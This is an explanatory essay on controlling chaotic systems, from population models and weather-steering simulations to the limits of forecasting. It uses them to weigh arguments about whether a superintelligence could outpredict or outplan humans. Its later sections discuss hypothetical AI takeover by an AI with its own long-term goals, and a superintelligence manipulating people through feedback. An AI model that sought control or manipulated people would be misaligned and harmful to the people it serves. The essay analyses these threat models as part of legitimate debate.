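2. Look for moments when the system almost returned to an earlier state. These reveal the unstable orbits. Choose the most useful one.
3. Estimate from the record how fast deviations from that orbit grow and in which direction. Then change some adjustable setting slightly and see how far the orbit moves.
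4. Wait until the system comes close to the orbit on its own.
5. Change the setting just enough to cancel the part of the deviation that would grow. The rest shrinks by itself.
6. Measure again and repeat.

The logistic map needs only one direction. At a growth rate of a = 3.9 it is chaotic, with an unstable equilibrium, or fixed value, at 0.744. Each year multiplies a small deviation d from this value by −1.9. Suppose that a manager can alter a slightly, perhaps by adding or removing food. Raising a by Δa raises next year's population by x(1−x)Δa, which is about 0.19Δa near the fixed value, so

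next year's deviation ≈ −1.9d + 0.19Δa

Setting this to zero gives Δa ≈ 10d. A deviation of 0.005 therefore needs a rise of 0.05 in a, or 1.3 per cent.

| Year | Deviation without corrections | Deviation with corrections | Change in a for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.0050 | +0.0050 | +1.3% |
| 1 | −0.0096 | −0.0002 | −0.06% |
| 2 | +0.0179 | −0.0000004 | almost none |
| 5 | −0.1329 | almost none | almost none |

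The manager must wait for the right moment to start. If a may change by no more than 1.3 per cent, the population has to come within 0.005 of the fixed value on its own, which would take roughly a hundred years if it visited all parts of its range equally often. The wait is longer if only smaller corrections are allowed. Ott and colleagues derived a formula for the average wait and tested it on a two-variable map, using 128 random starts for each setting. For that map, their formula implies that making the largest permitted correction ten times smaller makes the wait about 15 times longer.

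They argued that chaos can be an advantage. Small corrections to a system that repeats a stable cycle can only shift the cycle slightly, but in a chaotic system they can select any of many orbits, and an operator can switch between them without rebuilding the system. Random noise is the main difficulty. Steady noise below a certain size does no harm, but an occasional large kick throws the system off the orbit, and the operator must wait for it to return.

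### Feedback from the recent past

The method of Ott and colleagues requires fast measurement and a good estimate of where the orbit lies. The physicist Kestutis Pyragas proposed a simpler one in 1992. If the desired orbit repeats every τ seconds, apply a continuous push proportional to

x(t − τ) − x(t)

the difference between the state one period ago and the state now. On the orbit the two are equal and the push vanishes. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) notes that this method needs neither a reference copy of the orbit nor rapid sampling, but that it fails for highly unstable orbits.

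A version for the logistic map shows why. Let x be this year's population and y last year's, and add k(x − y) to the usual rule:

next year's population = 3.9x(1−x) + k(x − y)

With k = 0.5, deviations from 0.744 shrink by about 30 per cent a year, even though the manager never had to know the value 0.744. Any k between 0.45 and 1 works. No k would work if deviations were multiplied by −3 or a more negative number each year, or if they grew without changing sides. *On the Mechanism of Time-Delayed Feedback Control* (1996) finds that success in continuous systems depends on a similar condition, which concerns how neighbouring paths revolve around the orbit, and supports this with an electronic circuit. Delayed feedback has since become the most established way to control such orbits, according to *Experimental control of chaos by variable and distributed delay feedback* (2012).

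### Ribbons, hearts and brain slices

William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano controlled a real chaotic system within months of the 1990 paper. They used a thin metal ribbon whose stiffness changes in a magnetic field, and an oscillating field made it bend chaotically. By adjusting the field slightly, they held the ribbon in a motion that repeated every cycle of the field, or every two cycles, and switched between the two at will, all without any equations for the ribbon.

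In 1992 Alan Garfinkel and colleagues tried a related method on pieces of rabbit heart muscle that a drug had made beat irregularly. They gave the tissue electrical pulses at moments calculated from its latest beats, and in most attempts the beating became regular. A pulse can bring a beat forward but can't delay one, so they could adjust the beat in only one direction, whereas the ribbon could be adjusted in both. In 1994 Steven Schiff and colleagues used a similar method on slices of rat brain that fired in bursts like those seen between epileptic seizures. They could make the bursts more regular, or less regular by reversing the rule.

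Neither result shows that the tissue was chaotic. In 1995 David Christini and James Collins successfully applied the same kind of control to a simulated nerve cell that was noisy but not chaotic. The experiments also used isolated tissue, so they do not show that the method could stop an arrhythmia or a seizure in a patient.

Newer work replaces the hand-built rule with a learned one. *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) tests a network-based controller on a simulated system of eight linked variables. When a change in the driving force pushed the system towards different behaviour, the controller kept it much closer to its original attractor, preserving its typical behaviour without selecting a particular path.

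### Low-fuel paths through space

A spacecraft moving under the gravity of the Earth, the Moon and the sun can also follow a chaotic path, and mission planners have used this to save fuel. In 1982 NASA began moving a satellite called ISEE-3 from its position between the Earth and the sun. A series of small engine burns and five close passes of the Moon, the last about 120 km above the surface, sent it to the comet Giacobini–Zinner, which it reached in September 1985. In 1991 the Japanese probe Hiten had too little fuel to enter lunar orbit by the usual route. Edward Belbruno and James Miller found a route that went about 1.5 million km from the Earth, where the sun's pull reshaped the orbit so that the probe reached the Moon at low speed. The trip took about five months instead of a few days.

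Planners computed these paths in advance from well-tested equations, in near-empty space where little disturbs a spacecraft. They did not use the 1990 method, which needs changes for systems without friction, as *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* explains. Operators still had to track each craft and correct its course. Near ISEE-3's original post, a deviation grows about 2.7-fold every 23 days, so delaying a correction of 10 centimetres a second by 60 days would increase it to about 1.4 metres a second.

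### How much must a controller measure?

Tracking a chaotic system takes a minimum number of new bits per unit of time, its entropy rate. Holding a system near an unstable state has a similar minimum, a result engineers call the data-rate theorem. Suppose the manager of the logistic population knows only that the deviation lies in a certain interval. The interval grows 1.9-fold each year. Changing the parameter *a* shifts the interval but does not narrow it, so only a new measurement can do that. A one-bit measurement showing which half of the interval the population is in halves the width. The interval is then 1.9/2, or 0.95, times as wide as a year earlier, and control is possible. At fewer than log₂ 1.9, or 0.93, bits a year on average, the interval widens without limit, whatever corrections the manager makes.

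For a system with several growing directions, *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that each direction needs its own stream of data. If deviations in direction i grow by a factor of mᵢ per step, the total must be at least

log₂ m₁ + log₂ m₂ + … bits per step

*Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) finds that for a linear system with one variable and no disturbances, the long-run bit rate necessary for stabilization is also sufficient. *Robustness of critical bit rates for practical stabilization of networked control systems* (2016) gives a version of this result for certain nonlinear systems, where an entropy sets the lowest bit rate that keeps the state inside a chosen region.

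These minimums are small compared with what modern instruments collect, but the data must cover the directions in which deviations grow and must arrive in time. *Stability borders of feedback control of delayed measured systems* lists three delays in any control loop: measuring, computing the correction, and waiting for the system to respond. In the logistic example, if the manager has only last year's count and bases each correction on it alone, the best rule reduces deviations by just 5 per cent a year. If deviations doubled each year instead of growing 1.9-fold, no such rule would work. *Improved control of delayed measured systems* develops other strategies. For example, a manager who also remembers past corrections can estimate the present state from the old count.

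### Why one early push fails

Pushing a chaotic system earlier takes less effort because the effect has longer to grow, but it doesn't make the outcome any more certain. The controller's uncertainty about the state grows at the same rate as the effect of the push. If a push of size p acts on a state known to within u, then after a time t the push has moved the system by about pe^(λt) and the uncertainty has grown to ue^(λt), so the ratio of the two is still p/u. Every disturbance that arrives after the push adds more uncertainty.

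Suppose the manager measures the population once, to within 0.0001, and fixes ten years of corrections in advance. The corrections cancel the known deviation but not the measurement error, which grows 1.9-fold a year and reaches about 0.06 by year ten. If the manager instead measures every year with the same instrument, the deviation never exceeds about 0.0002, because each correction removes what is left of the previous error. An unmeasured change in the food supply in year three would ruin the fixed plan, but a manager who kept measuring would correct for it in year four.

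Steering takes less force if the goal is only to avoid certain outcomes. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) considers Lorenz's equations in a regime where the motion is chaotic for a while and then settles into a steady state. It computes a set of safe states from which, whatever the next disturbance, a small correction can bring the system to another safe state. Corrections of at most 0.055 kept the motion chaotic against disturbances of up to 0.080. The corrections can be smaller than the disturbances because the controller only has to reach the nearest safe state, not undo each disturbance. It still has to observe the state before each correction.

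### Steering simulated weather

The meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed in 2002 that people might control the weather by this kind of feedback, using small, carefully designed changes to the atmosphere. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested the idea on Lorenz's three equations. One simulation played the part of nature, and the control program could see it only through noisy measurements. The goal was to keep the state in one of the attractor's two spirals, which it normally leaves after 2.3 trips on average. The program worked as follows:

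1. Measure the state every 0.08 time units, with a typical error of 1.4 in each variable, and combine the measurements with a three-member ensemble forecast. This gives the state to within about 0.32.
2. Run the ensemble four trips ahead.
3. If any member crosses to the other spiral, compare it with a member that stays.
4. Use the difference between the two to choose the direction of a small push, and push nature at each of the next seven time steps.
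5. Measure again.

Pushes of size 0.05 kept the state in the chosen spiral for the full run of about 106 trips in 39 of 40 runs. Each push was far smaller than the uncertainty about the state, so no single push could have decided the outcome. Many pushes failed to prevent the predicted crossing at first, but control was much less successful without them. Pushes of 0.02 worked in only 2 of 40 runs, and pushes of 0.5 worked in 21. Random pushes were ineffective, and forecasts shorter than about 2.5 trips rarely gave enough warning.

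Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, then avoided extreme events in a larger toy atmosphere that the program could only partly observe. Other groups have tried model predictive control, which plans several pushes ahead, applies only the first, measures the result and plans again. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) describes both this approach and a single early intervention for a physics-based weather model. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) applies model predictive control to Miyoshi and Sun's test.

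In 2022 Japan launched a research programme under its Moonshot scheme to reduce damage from typhoons and heavy rain by 2050. One project aims to make rain fall over the sea before moist air reaches land. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) progress report *Artificial generation of upstream maritime heavy rains to govern intense-rain-induced disasters* (2026) describes simulations in which virtual structures at sea slow the wind and trigger rain. JST's *Typhoon Control Research Aiming for a Safe and Prosperous Society* (2023) describes a Moonshot project on typhoons that has aimed for changes of around 5 metres a second in maximum wind speed.

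Machine-learning models make it much faster to search for interventions. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) used GenCast to search, in 219 cases of extreme rain from 2022, for changes to temperature and wind that would reduce the rain forecast for the following 12 hours. *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) used Aurora, looking for times and places where small errors would grow fastest over the next few days and applying nudges there. *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to storm tracks.

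Every result in this table comes from a simulation:

| Simulated intervention | Source | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Structures at sea, Kyushu rain of August 2021 | JST | About 20% less rain in the target area |
| Structures at sea, places chosen by an effectiveness index | JST | 5–8% less intense heavy rain |
| Dry ice dropped into clouds, July 2020 rain | JST | 15% lower 24-hour maximum |
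| Changed temperature and wind in GenCast | Ueyama and colleagues | 31–85% less rain, depending on strength |
| Nudges in Aurora, Hurricane Sandy of 2012 | The Debrief | Track moved about 300 miles |
| Nudges in Aurora, California storm of 2022 | The Debrief | About 5% less damaging rain |

The largest effects come from the learned models, but these are also the least trustworthy, because a search for the most effective push can exploit a flaw in the network. Ueyama and colleagues showed this with an older search method designed to fool forecasting models. It cut the rain by 95 per cent, but in some cases the rain vanished with no increase nearby. Their own method keeps the altered weather closer to what GenCast has learned is realistic, and it moved much of the rain to neighbouring areas, as one would expect of real air. They applied the same changes in GraphCast for three example cases,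 and rainfall decreased clearly in two and partly in the third, a typhoon in Japan. They haven't yet tried the changes in a physics-based model, which they describe as the more rigorous test.

Aurora also probably understates how quickly unmeasured small disturbances would spoil a planned nudge, because it shows no sign of the multi-scale butterfly effect. This matters less for nudges as large as today's measurement errors. The Aurora experiments are hard to check by repeating the search in a full physical model of the atmosphere, an approach that *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) calls computationally impractical.

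### What has happened outside the computer?

No one has shown that a small, well-timed push can steer a real storm. From 1962 to 1983, the American Project Stormfury dropped silver iodide into hurricanes to weaken them. Winds fell by 10 to 30 per cent on four of the eight days when aircraft seeded a storm, but researchers later saw similar changes in unseeded hurricanes. Miyoshi and Sun write that cloud seeding in general has had limited success, mainly because it works only in air that already holds more moisture than it can keep as vapour.

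The Moonshot project's field work has only begun. In the winter of 2025–26 it carried out a preliminary seeding flight experiment over Toyama Bay and found problems in coordinating aircraft and choosing clouds. JST plans a second winter of flights and expects weather-control experiments around 2030. The project has dropped one method, heating the air with microwaves. A one-megawatt transmitter could warm the air just above it by about 1 °C an hour, but a kilometre away the beam would be only 40 metres wide, while a storm cloud is several kilometres across.

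A push that is small for the atmosphere may be enormous by human standards. Warming a layer of air 1 km deep by one degree over an area 100 km square takes about 10¹⁶ joules, the output of a large power station for four months. Huang and colleagues say that the interventions in their idealised models stay below 2 per cent of the system's total energy. The world's winds carry about as much energy as humanity uses in a year, so 2 per cent would be about a week's use. Cloud seeding needs much less energy because it releases heat that the water vapour already holds, but it works only where suitable clouds exist.

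It would also be hard to tell whether an intervention had worked. JST estimates that suitable conditions for its sea structures occur about four times a year in Kyushu and neighbouring Yamaguchi. If the structures reduced rain by 6.5 per cent, and forecasts of a storm's total rain were typically wrong by 30 per cent, the average measured effect over n storms would be uncertain by 30/√n per cent. It would then take about 85 storms, or 21 years, before the effect was twice the uncertainty. Better forecasts or a larger effect would shorten this.

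### When others push too

No single operator controls the atmosphere. If one country nudges a storm away from its coast, the storm may hit a neighbour, and a neighbour with the same technology could nudge it back. The second push would need to be larger because the deviation would have grown in the meantime, but the first country could not rely on its early push without continuing to measure and respond. People also change the air unintentionally with their farms, cities and ships, and any change the controller fails to measure grows along with the planned one.

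Japan's Cabinet Office acknowledges that weather control could cause unforeseen damage and may need domestic or international agreement in advance. JST's legal researchers found that Japan's compensation system could not adequately cover people harmed by an intervention. Continual measurement also gives a hostile actor another target. Ueyama and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which false data equivalent to tampering with a single satellite skewed a machine-learning weather forecast. A controller that relied on such a forecast would push in the wrong direction.

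## Do these limits cap what a superintelligence could foresee?

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for AI Impacts, challenges the common assumption that an intelligence far above the human level would see much further ahead. Its imagined superintelligence has unlimited computing power and memory, so any limit on it also applies to weaker systems. A controller that keeps measuring can still manage with short forecasts.

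### The argument from chaos

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every forecast starts with some error. Better instruments can shrink it, but heat and quantum mechanics prevent anyone from removing it.
2. In a chaotic system the error grows exponentially until it swamps the forecast.
3. So beyond some date nobody can reliably predict what the system will do, however intelligent they are.
4. Some things that people care about are chaotic, probably including parts of human behaviour.
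5. Any skill that depends on predicting those things therefore has a ceiling.

The first three steps are sound, although "some date" may be very distant, as it is for the planets. The evidence for the fourth, a claim about brains, is mixed. The fifth is true as stated, but it is easy to overestimate how many skills depend on such predictions.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) uses three games to illustrate headroom, the gap between human ability and the best possible ability. Tic-tac-toe has none, because almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw. Chess has plenty, and computers have played it better than humans since 1997. In pinball, the ball's path is too chaotic for anyone to plan more than a few bounces ahead, so superhuman planning would add little.

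A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that the pinball calculation describes a table with no player. It shows that the ball is unpredictable but doesn't show how well anyone could play. A skilled player tries to keep the ball away from the disks and close to the flippers, and AI Impacts itself says a machine could beat people that way or by reacting faster.

### How chaotic is the brain?

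The evidence is best at the smallest scales. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments on nerve cells from squid, sea slugs and lobsters. Some of these cells fired regularly or chaotically depending on conditions, though a few of those conditions were very unlike those in a living animal. In another experiment, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamander larvae and of people. Below 9 flashes a second, the retina responded to every flash in the same way. Above 9, the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 every fourth, and above 15 it was chaotic. May's population model becomes chaotic through the same sequence of doublings.

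Researchers disagree about whether the whole brain is chaotic. An electrode on the scalp records millions of cells at once. Some analyses of normal recordings find chaos, but others show that certain kinds of noise would look the same. Recordings of epileptic seizures look much more clearly chaotic, but a seizure is a poor guide to ordinary thought. An article from the Japanese research institute RIKEN (2024) describes a model in which chaos helps the brain estimate probabilities, and quotes one of the model's creators, who says that how far small disturbances spread in the brain "is still a debate".

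The brain may also differ from the weather in regulating itself. Several specialists in complex systems stressed this difference in The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather*, and one pointed out that neural circuits can turn down their own chaos when they attend to a faint signal. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from electrodes inside the brains of twenty people over 3 to 12 days of ordinary life. Their brain networks formed stable states that predicted behaviour, with bursts of chaotic activity when behaviour changed. If that is typical, people are most predictable while they continue an activity and least predictable when they are about to stop.

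Heninger and Johnson's strongest claim holds only if proteins, cells and networks in the brain each amplify uncertainty about atoms in turn, until behaviour becomes unpredictable. Chaos at some of these levels is not enough, because the uncertainty will not reach behaviour if the errors average out at any one of them, as the motions of molecules do in the pressure of a gas. AI Impacts thinks that amplification at every level is likely in some parts of the brain some of the time, but concedes that this is hard to show.

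### Predicting one person

AI Impacts concludes that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, because the Lyapunov time of chaotic neural activity is usually shorter than that. But the Lyapunov time measures only how fast errors grow, and the forecast horizon also depends on how small they are at the start. During a seizure, errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so a copy accurate to one part in a million would follow the original for about 20 doublings, or 6 to 10 seconds. Even so, following the same activity for an hour would require a starting state correct to about 2,700 decimal places.

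A better objection is that predicting what someone will do rarely requires predicting every nerve impulse. The planets stay predictable long after a chaotic asteroid becomes unpredictable, because the asteroid hardly disturbs them. Similarly, a woman's neurons could become unpredictable within seconds while her job, language and usual breakfast remain predictable for years. AI Impacts accepts that much behaviour is predictable in this way. The exact words of a conversation next month, however, are probably unpredictable.

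Heninger and Johnson infer that chaos would make people harder to manipulate, because a superintelligence could not test a thousand messages on a simulated copy of a particular person and find one certain to work. It might still simulate many slightly different copies and learn that one message works on 70 in 100 and another on 30. AI Impacts replies that these odds may themselves change chaotically, which would make this method fail too, but nobody knows whether they do.

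Commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that human manipulators succeed without simulating anyone. They can watch how the victim reacts and adjust, which is feedback control. One commenter found this mildly reassuring, because a manipulator who has to keep making corrections loses influence when the victim is out of contact, for example on a nature retreat.

### Copying a brain

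Whole brain emulation means simulating a brain in enough detail to reproduce what it does. AI Impacts lists estimates of the computing power this would take, from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations a second, and argues that chaos makes the higher estimates more likely. If a neuron behaves chaotically, a simple model of it may fail, and the simulation would then have to model proteins or even atoms. Some researchers use the difficulty of emulation as an upper bound on the difficulty of building a machine with general human abilities, so harder emulation would raise that bound.

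This is a reasonable argument about reproducing one person's future, but a weak one about building a mind as capable as a person's. A climate emulator can produce realistic weather without matching any real day, and an emulated brain could be as clever as the original while making different choices. One commenter argues that if chaos is useful to the brain, it is useful only as a source of randomness, which a random-number generator could replace. That seems right unless the brain depends on quantum effects that ordinary computers can't reproduce efficiently, and AI Impacts knows of no evidence that human brains do.

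### What would a ten-thousandfold better measurement buy?

If a superintelligence built instruments 10,000 times more accurate than today's, then by the horizon formula its forecasts would last longer by ln(10,000)/λ. This is 9.2 Lyapunov times, or enough time for the error to double 13.3 times.

| System | Extra time from a ten-thousandfold better start |
|---|---|
| Brain activity during a seizure | 4 to 7 seconds |
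| Baltic plankton in a tank | about 160 days, if chaos were the only obstacle |
| Logistic map | 13 years |
| Inner planets | 40 to 50 million years |

Weather forecasts would gain less than the formula implies, because smaller errors grow faster. If errors kept growing at today's rate, a 10,000-fold improvement in precision would add 20 days. Estimates for the mid-latitudes instead give about five extra days for the first tenfold improvement and only two or three more for the remaining thousandfold. Further precision adds almost nothing.

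The results in the table depend on how fast each system amplifies errors, which the forecaster's intelligence does not change. A more intelligent forecaster can still choose a different question, as climate scientists do when they predict average July weather instead of the weather in a particular July.

### Not omniscient, but how far above humans?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, similarly expects even very powerful AI to predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than is possible now. The essay names five limits on what extra intelligence can achieve, which the interactive summary *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* lists as slow experiments, missing data, intrinsic complexity (which includes chaos), human constraints and physical law. But he expects intelligence to find ways around many of the limits other than complexity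 over time.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that much of the error is unavoidable and that people are already close to the limit. Heninger and Johnson show only that a limit exists, not how close humans are to it.

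Several critics of the chaos argument distinguish limits on prediction from limits on capability. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* agreed with the title but still saw ample room for AI to surpass humans. He imagined an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually able people, each thinking 100 times faster than normal. He thought it could not forecast the weather in Paris a year ahead but would be far more capable than humanity.

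*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the simplest version of the argument would also rule out human planning. If chaos is common and planning needs prediction, humans should be unable to plan, yet they have reached the moon. To argue that a superintelligence would plan little better than humans, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world. AlphaFold's success in predicting protein structures suggests they have not.

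Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra intelligence helps less with long-term goals, so humans with specialised AI tools might be able to compete with a superintelligent system. They cited Swedish data in which doctors and lawyers had higher cognitive scores than mayors and chief executives. AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence helps less where chaos matters, but thinks their conclusion is probably false because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

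The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Asia Times, thinks that intelligence has an upper bound and that clever people are not far below it, though machines would have other advantages such as speed. *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers a parallel argument from computational complexity by arguing that a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns. In chess, for example, a player who is slightly better at every move wins far more than half the games.

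### The forecasting record

Forecasting tournaments directly test whether humans are near the limit of what can be predicted. Contestants give probabilities for events such as elections or oil prices, and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The people with the best records are called superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier account of its tests, reported that the statistician Nate Silver had expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match superforecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had expected one or two.

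Cowen was closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. However, the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024, so it had to extrapolate.

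On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent under 150 hours on it. The win is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and the questions cover only about four months. Rankings against the whole field can also overstate a bot's skill. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that one of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 contestants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

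Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the real outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the series:

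| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Individually, though, four professionals still beat every bot.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has matched trained humans without clearly passing them. But AI would also get these scores if it were on its way past the human level. If the bots' score stays near zero for several years while their underlying models keep improving, that will be evidence of a ceiling. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

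An older result suggests that chaos was not the main limit on most people's forecasts. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. If the ordinary forecasters' initial errors were a tenth as large as those that make a forecast useless, then under the horizon formula, forecasting five times as far ahead would require initial errors 10,000 times smaller. Both groups could read the same news, so the superforecasters can't have had such an advantage in data and must have used the information better.

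### Physics, data, attention or theory

How much a superintelligence would gain depends on what is holding back a particular forecast:

| Main limit | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Whether it rains in Paris on a given day next year | Almost nothing |
| Data | Next year's numbers of a species counted once a year | More and better measurement |
| Attention | An election with results scattered through hundreds of documents | Reading all of them |
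| Theory | How fast AI will improve | A better model of the process |

Current AI improves forecasting most where the limit is how much attention people can give a question. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) says that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take the author a week. For one question, an agent from the start-up Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The author works with Preseen, but figures from the Hindustan Times also suggest large savings. It reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the AI company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

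Data matter too. In a review of bot tournaments, Metaculus' *FutureEval* found that winning bots used an average of about 1.7 distinct research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others. This is only a correlation, and better developers may simply have used more sources.

AI forecasters look weakest or remain untested on theory. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that tests about a year earlier found AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, a few months before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

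Long-range forecasts are even harder to judge. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes how FutureSearch's system took five minutes to estimate a 7 per cent chance of halving respiratory infections in the United States by 2040. Nobody can score that forecast for 14 years, and even then a single outcome would be weak evidence of whether 7 per cent was right.

Some forecasts fail because people respond to them. AI Impacts describes financial markets as anti-inductive, meaning that traders who find a pattern exploit it until it disappears. An opponent can also choose to be unpredictable. If a guard picks one of two patrol routes each night by measuring radioactive decay, a superintelligence that knows everything about the guard still has only an even chance of guessing tonight's route, though it may be able to make a plan that works for either one.

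## Can long-range plans succeed without long-range forecasts?

A planner does not need to forecast a guard's route if the plan works whichever route the guard takes. If most long-range goals allow plans of that kind, the limits on forecasting restrict planners only a little. Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that the restriction is severe. They think superior intelligence helps less as goals become longer-term, because the distant future is unpredictable however clever the planner is.

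### Barak and Edelman's case

Barak and Edelman ask whether an AI with long-term goals of its own could take control of the world from people. They grant that such an AI might exist and might far outperform every human in many fields. But it would face people with their own powerful AI tools, which write software, design bridges and do other work that people can judge as soon as it is finished. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI company to have little advantage, because extra intelligence helps least in the chief executive's job.

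Forecasting skill helps with questions of intermediate difficulty. A rule of thumb can answer the easiest questions, and no method beats a guess from averages on the hardest. In weather forecasting, for example, the big computer models are most useful from a few days to about two weeks ahead.

The all-AI company could not plan as reliably as a chess program. A chess program may give up its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply, and the only full explanation of the move may be an enormous tree of replies and counter-replies. The tree is reliable because the rules fix exactly which moves are possible. A business strategy might depend on competitors responding in ten particular ways. If the planner can predict each response with 80 per cent confidence, the whole sequence has only about an 11 per cent chance of happening (0.8¹⁰).

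Barak and Edelman support this with data on Swedish men, who took a test of cognitive ability on entering the army. The average score is 5 and the standard deviation is 2:

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
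| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |

Jobs that need longer-range decisions generally pay more, yet the people in them score lower than doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers.

### Why the Swedish data prove little

In the same table, however, chief executives' scores rise with company size, and those who run the largest companies score almost as high as lawyers. These executives' decisions presumably reach further than those of someone with 15 employees.

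A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay gives other reasons not to infer much from the scores. Cognitive ability takes several loosely related forms, experience matters a great deal, and companies do not always appoint the best candidate. The averages describe the people who get the job, and a company could still gain a lot from appointing someone smarter. The commenter takes chief executives' high pay as a sign that their abilities, including cognitive ones, affect company performance.

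The data also don't cover superintelligence, since nobody in the sample was much cleverer than the cleverest humans. The test could not have detected such ability anyway, because its top score of 9 covers about the best 4 per cent of the population.

AI Impacts' objection that people are bad at many predictable things also applies to running a company. A human chief executive may miss a supplier's coming bankruptcy because nobody had time to read its accounts. By predicting such events, an AI chief executive could gain a large advantage before it reached the limits of prediction.

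### Correcting as you go

The essay's central argument, that unpredictable futures make long-range planning weak, depends on long-range plans needing long-range forecasts. Only open-loop plans, which fix every action in advance, need them. In a closed-loop plan, the planner measures the result along the way and corrects.

Suppose that errors in a system double every two days and an operator wants to keep it near a chosen state for 30 days. With an open-loop plan, the operator measures the state once, then calculates and applies 30 days of corrections. The measurement error doubles 15 times, growing by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. With a closed-loop plan, the operator measures every day with the same instrument and cancels whatever deviation it shows. Only the latest measurement error remains, and it grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, before the next measurement.

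| Time between measurements | Error growth in a 30-day plan | Error growth in a 300-day plan |
|---|---|---|
| No second measurement | 33,000 times | 10⁴⁵ times |
| One week | 11 times | 11 times |
| One day | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| One hour | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |

If the measurement error is ε and the plan fails when the error reaches Δ, the operator must measure at least once every

2 log₂(Δ/ε) days

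This is the horizon formula, which here gives the longest time the operator can safely go between measurements. With a tolerance 100 times the measurement error, that is about 13 days, whether the plan lasts a month or a century.

Under the formula, speed can also substitute for accuracy, since checking two days sooner helps as much as doubling the instrument's precision. One critic of Heninger's pinball argument gives the example of a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors without a theory of its opponent's psychology. A high-speed camera films the opponent's hand as it moves, and the robot forms the winning shape in time.

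The calculation assumes that the operator knows what each correction will do and can push hard enough. It also ignores outside disturbances, which add to the error between measurements. Even so, people have carried out long-range plans in this way. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox, nobody could have forecast where the disease would be in five years. Health workers searched for new cases, vaccinated the people around them and went wherever the disease appeared next. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

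Feedback also lets short-range skill add up to long-range success. If a company's better monthly decisions make it grow 1 per cent faster each month than its rival, its size relative to the rival's will increase 3.3-fold in ten years, even if nobody there looks more than a month ahead. Barak and Edelman reasonably reply that people with AI tools could make equally good monthly decisions.

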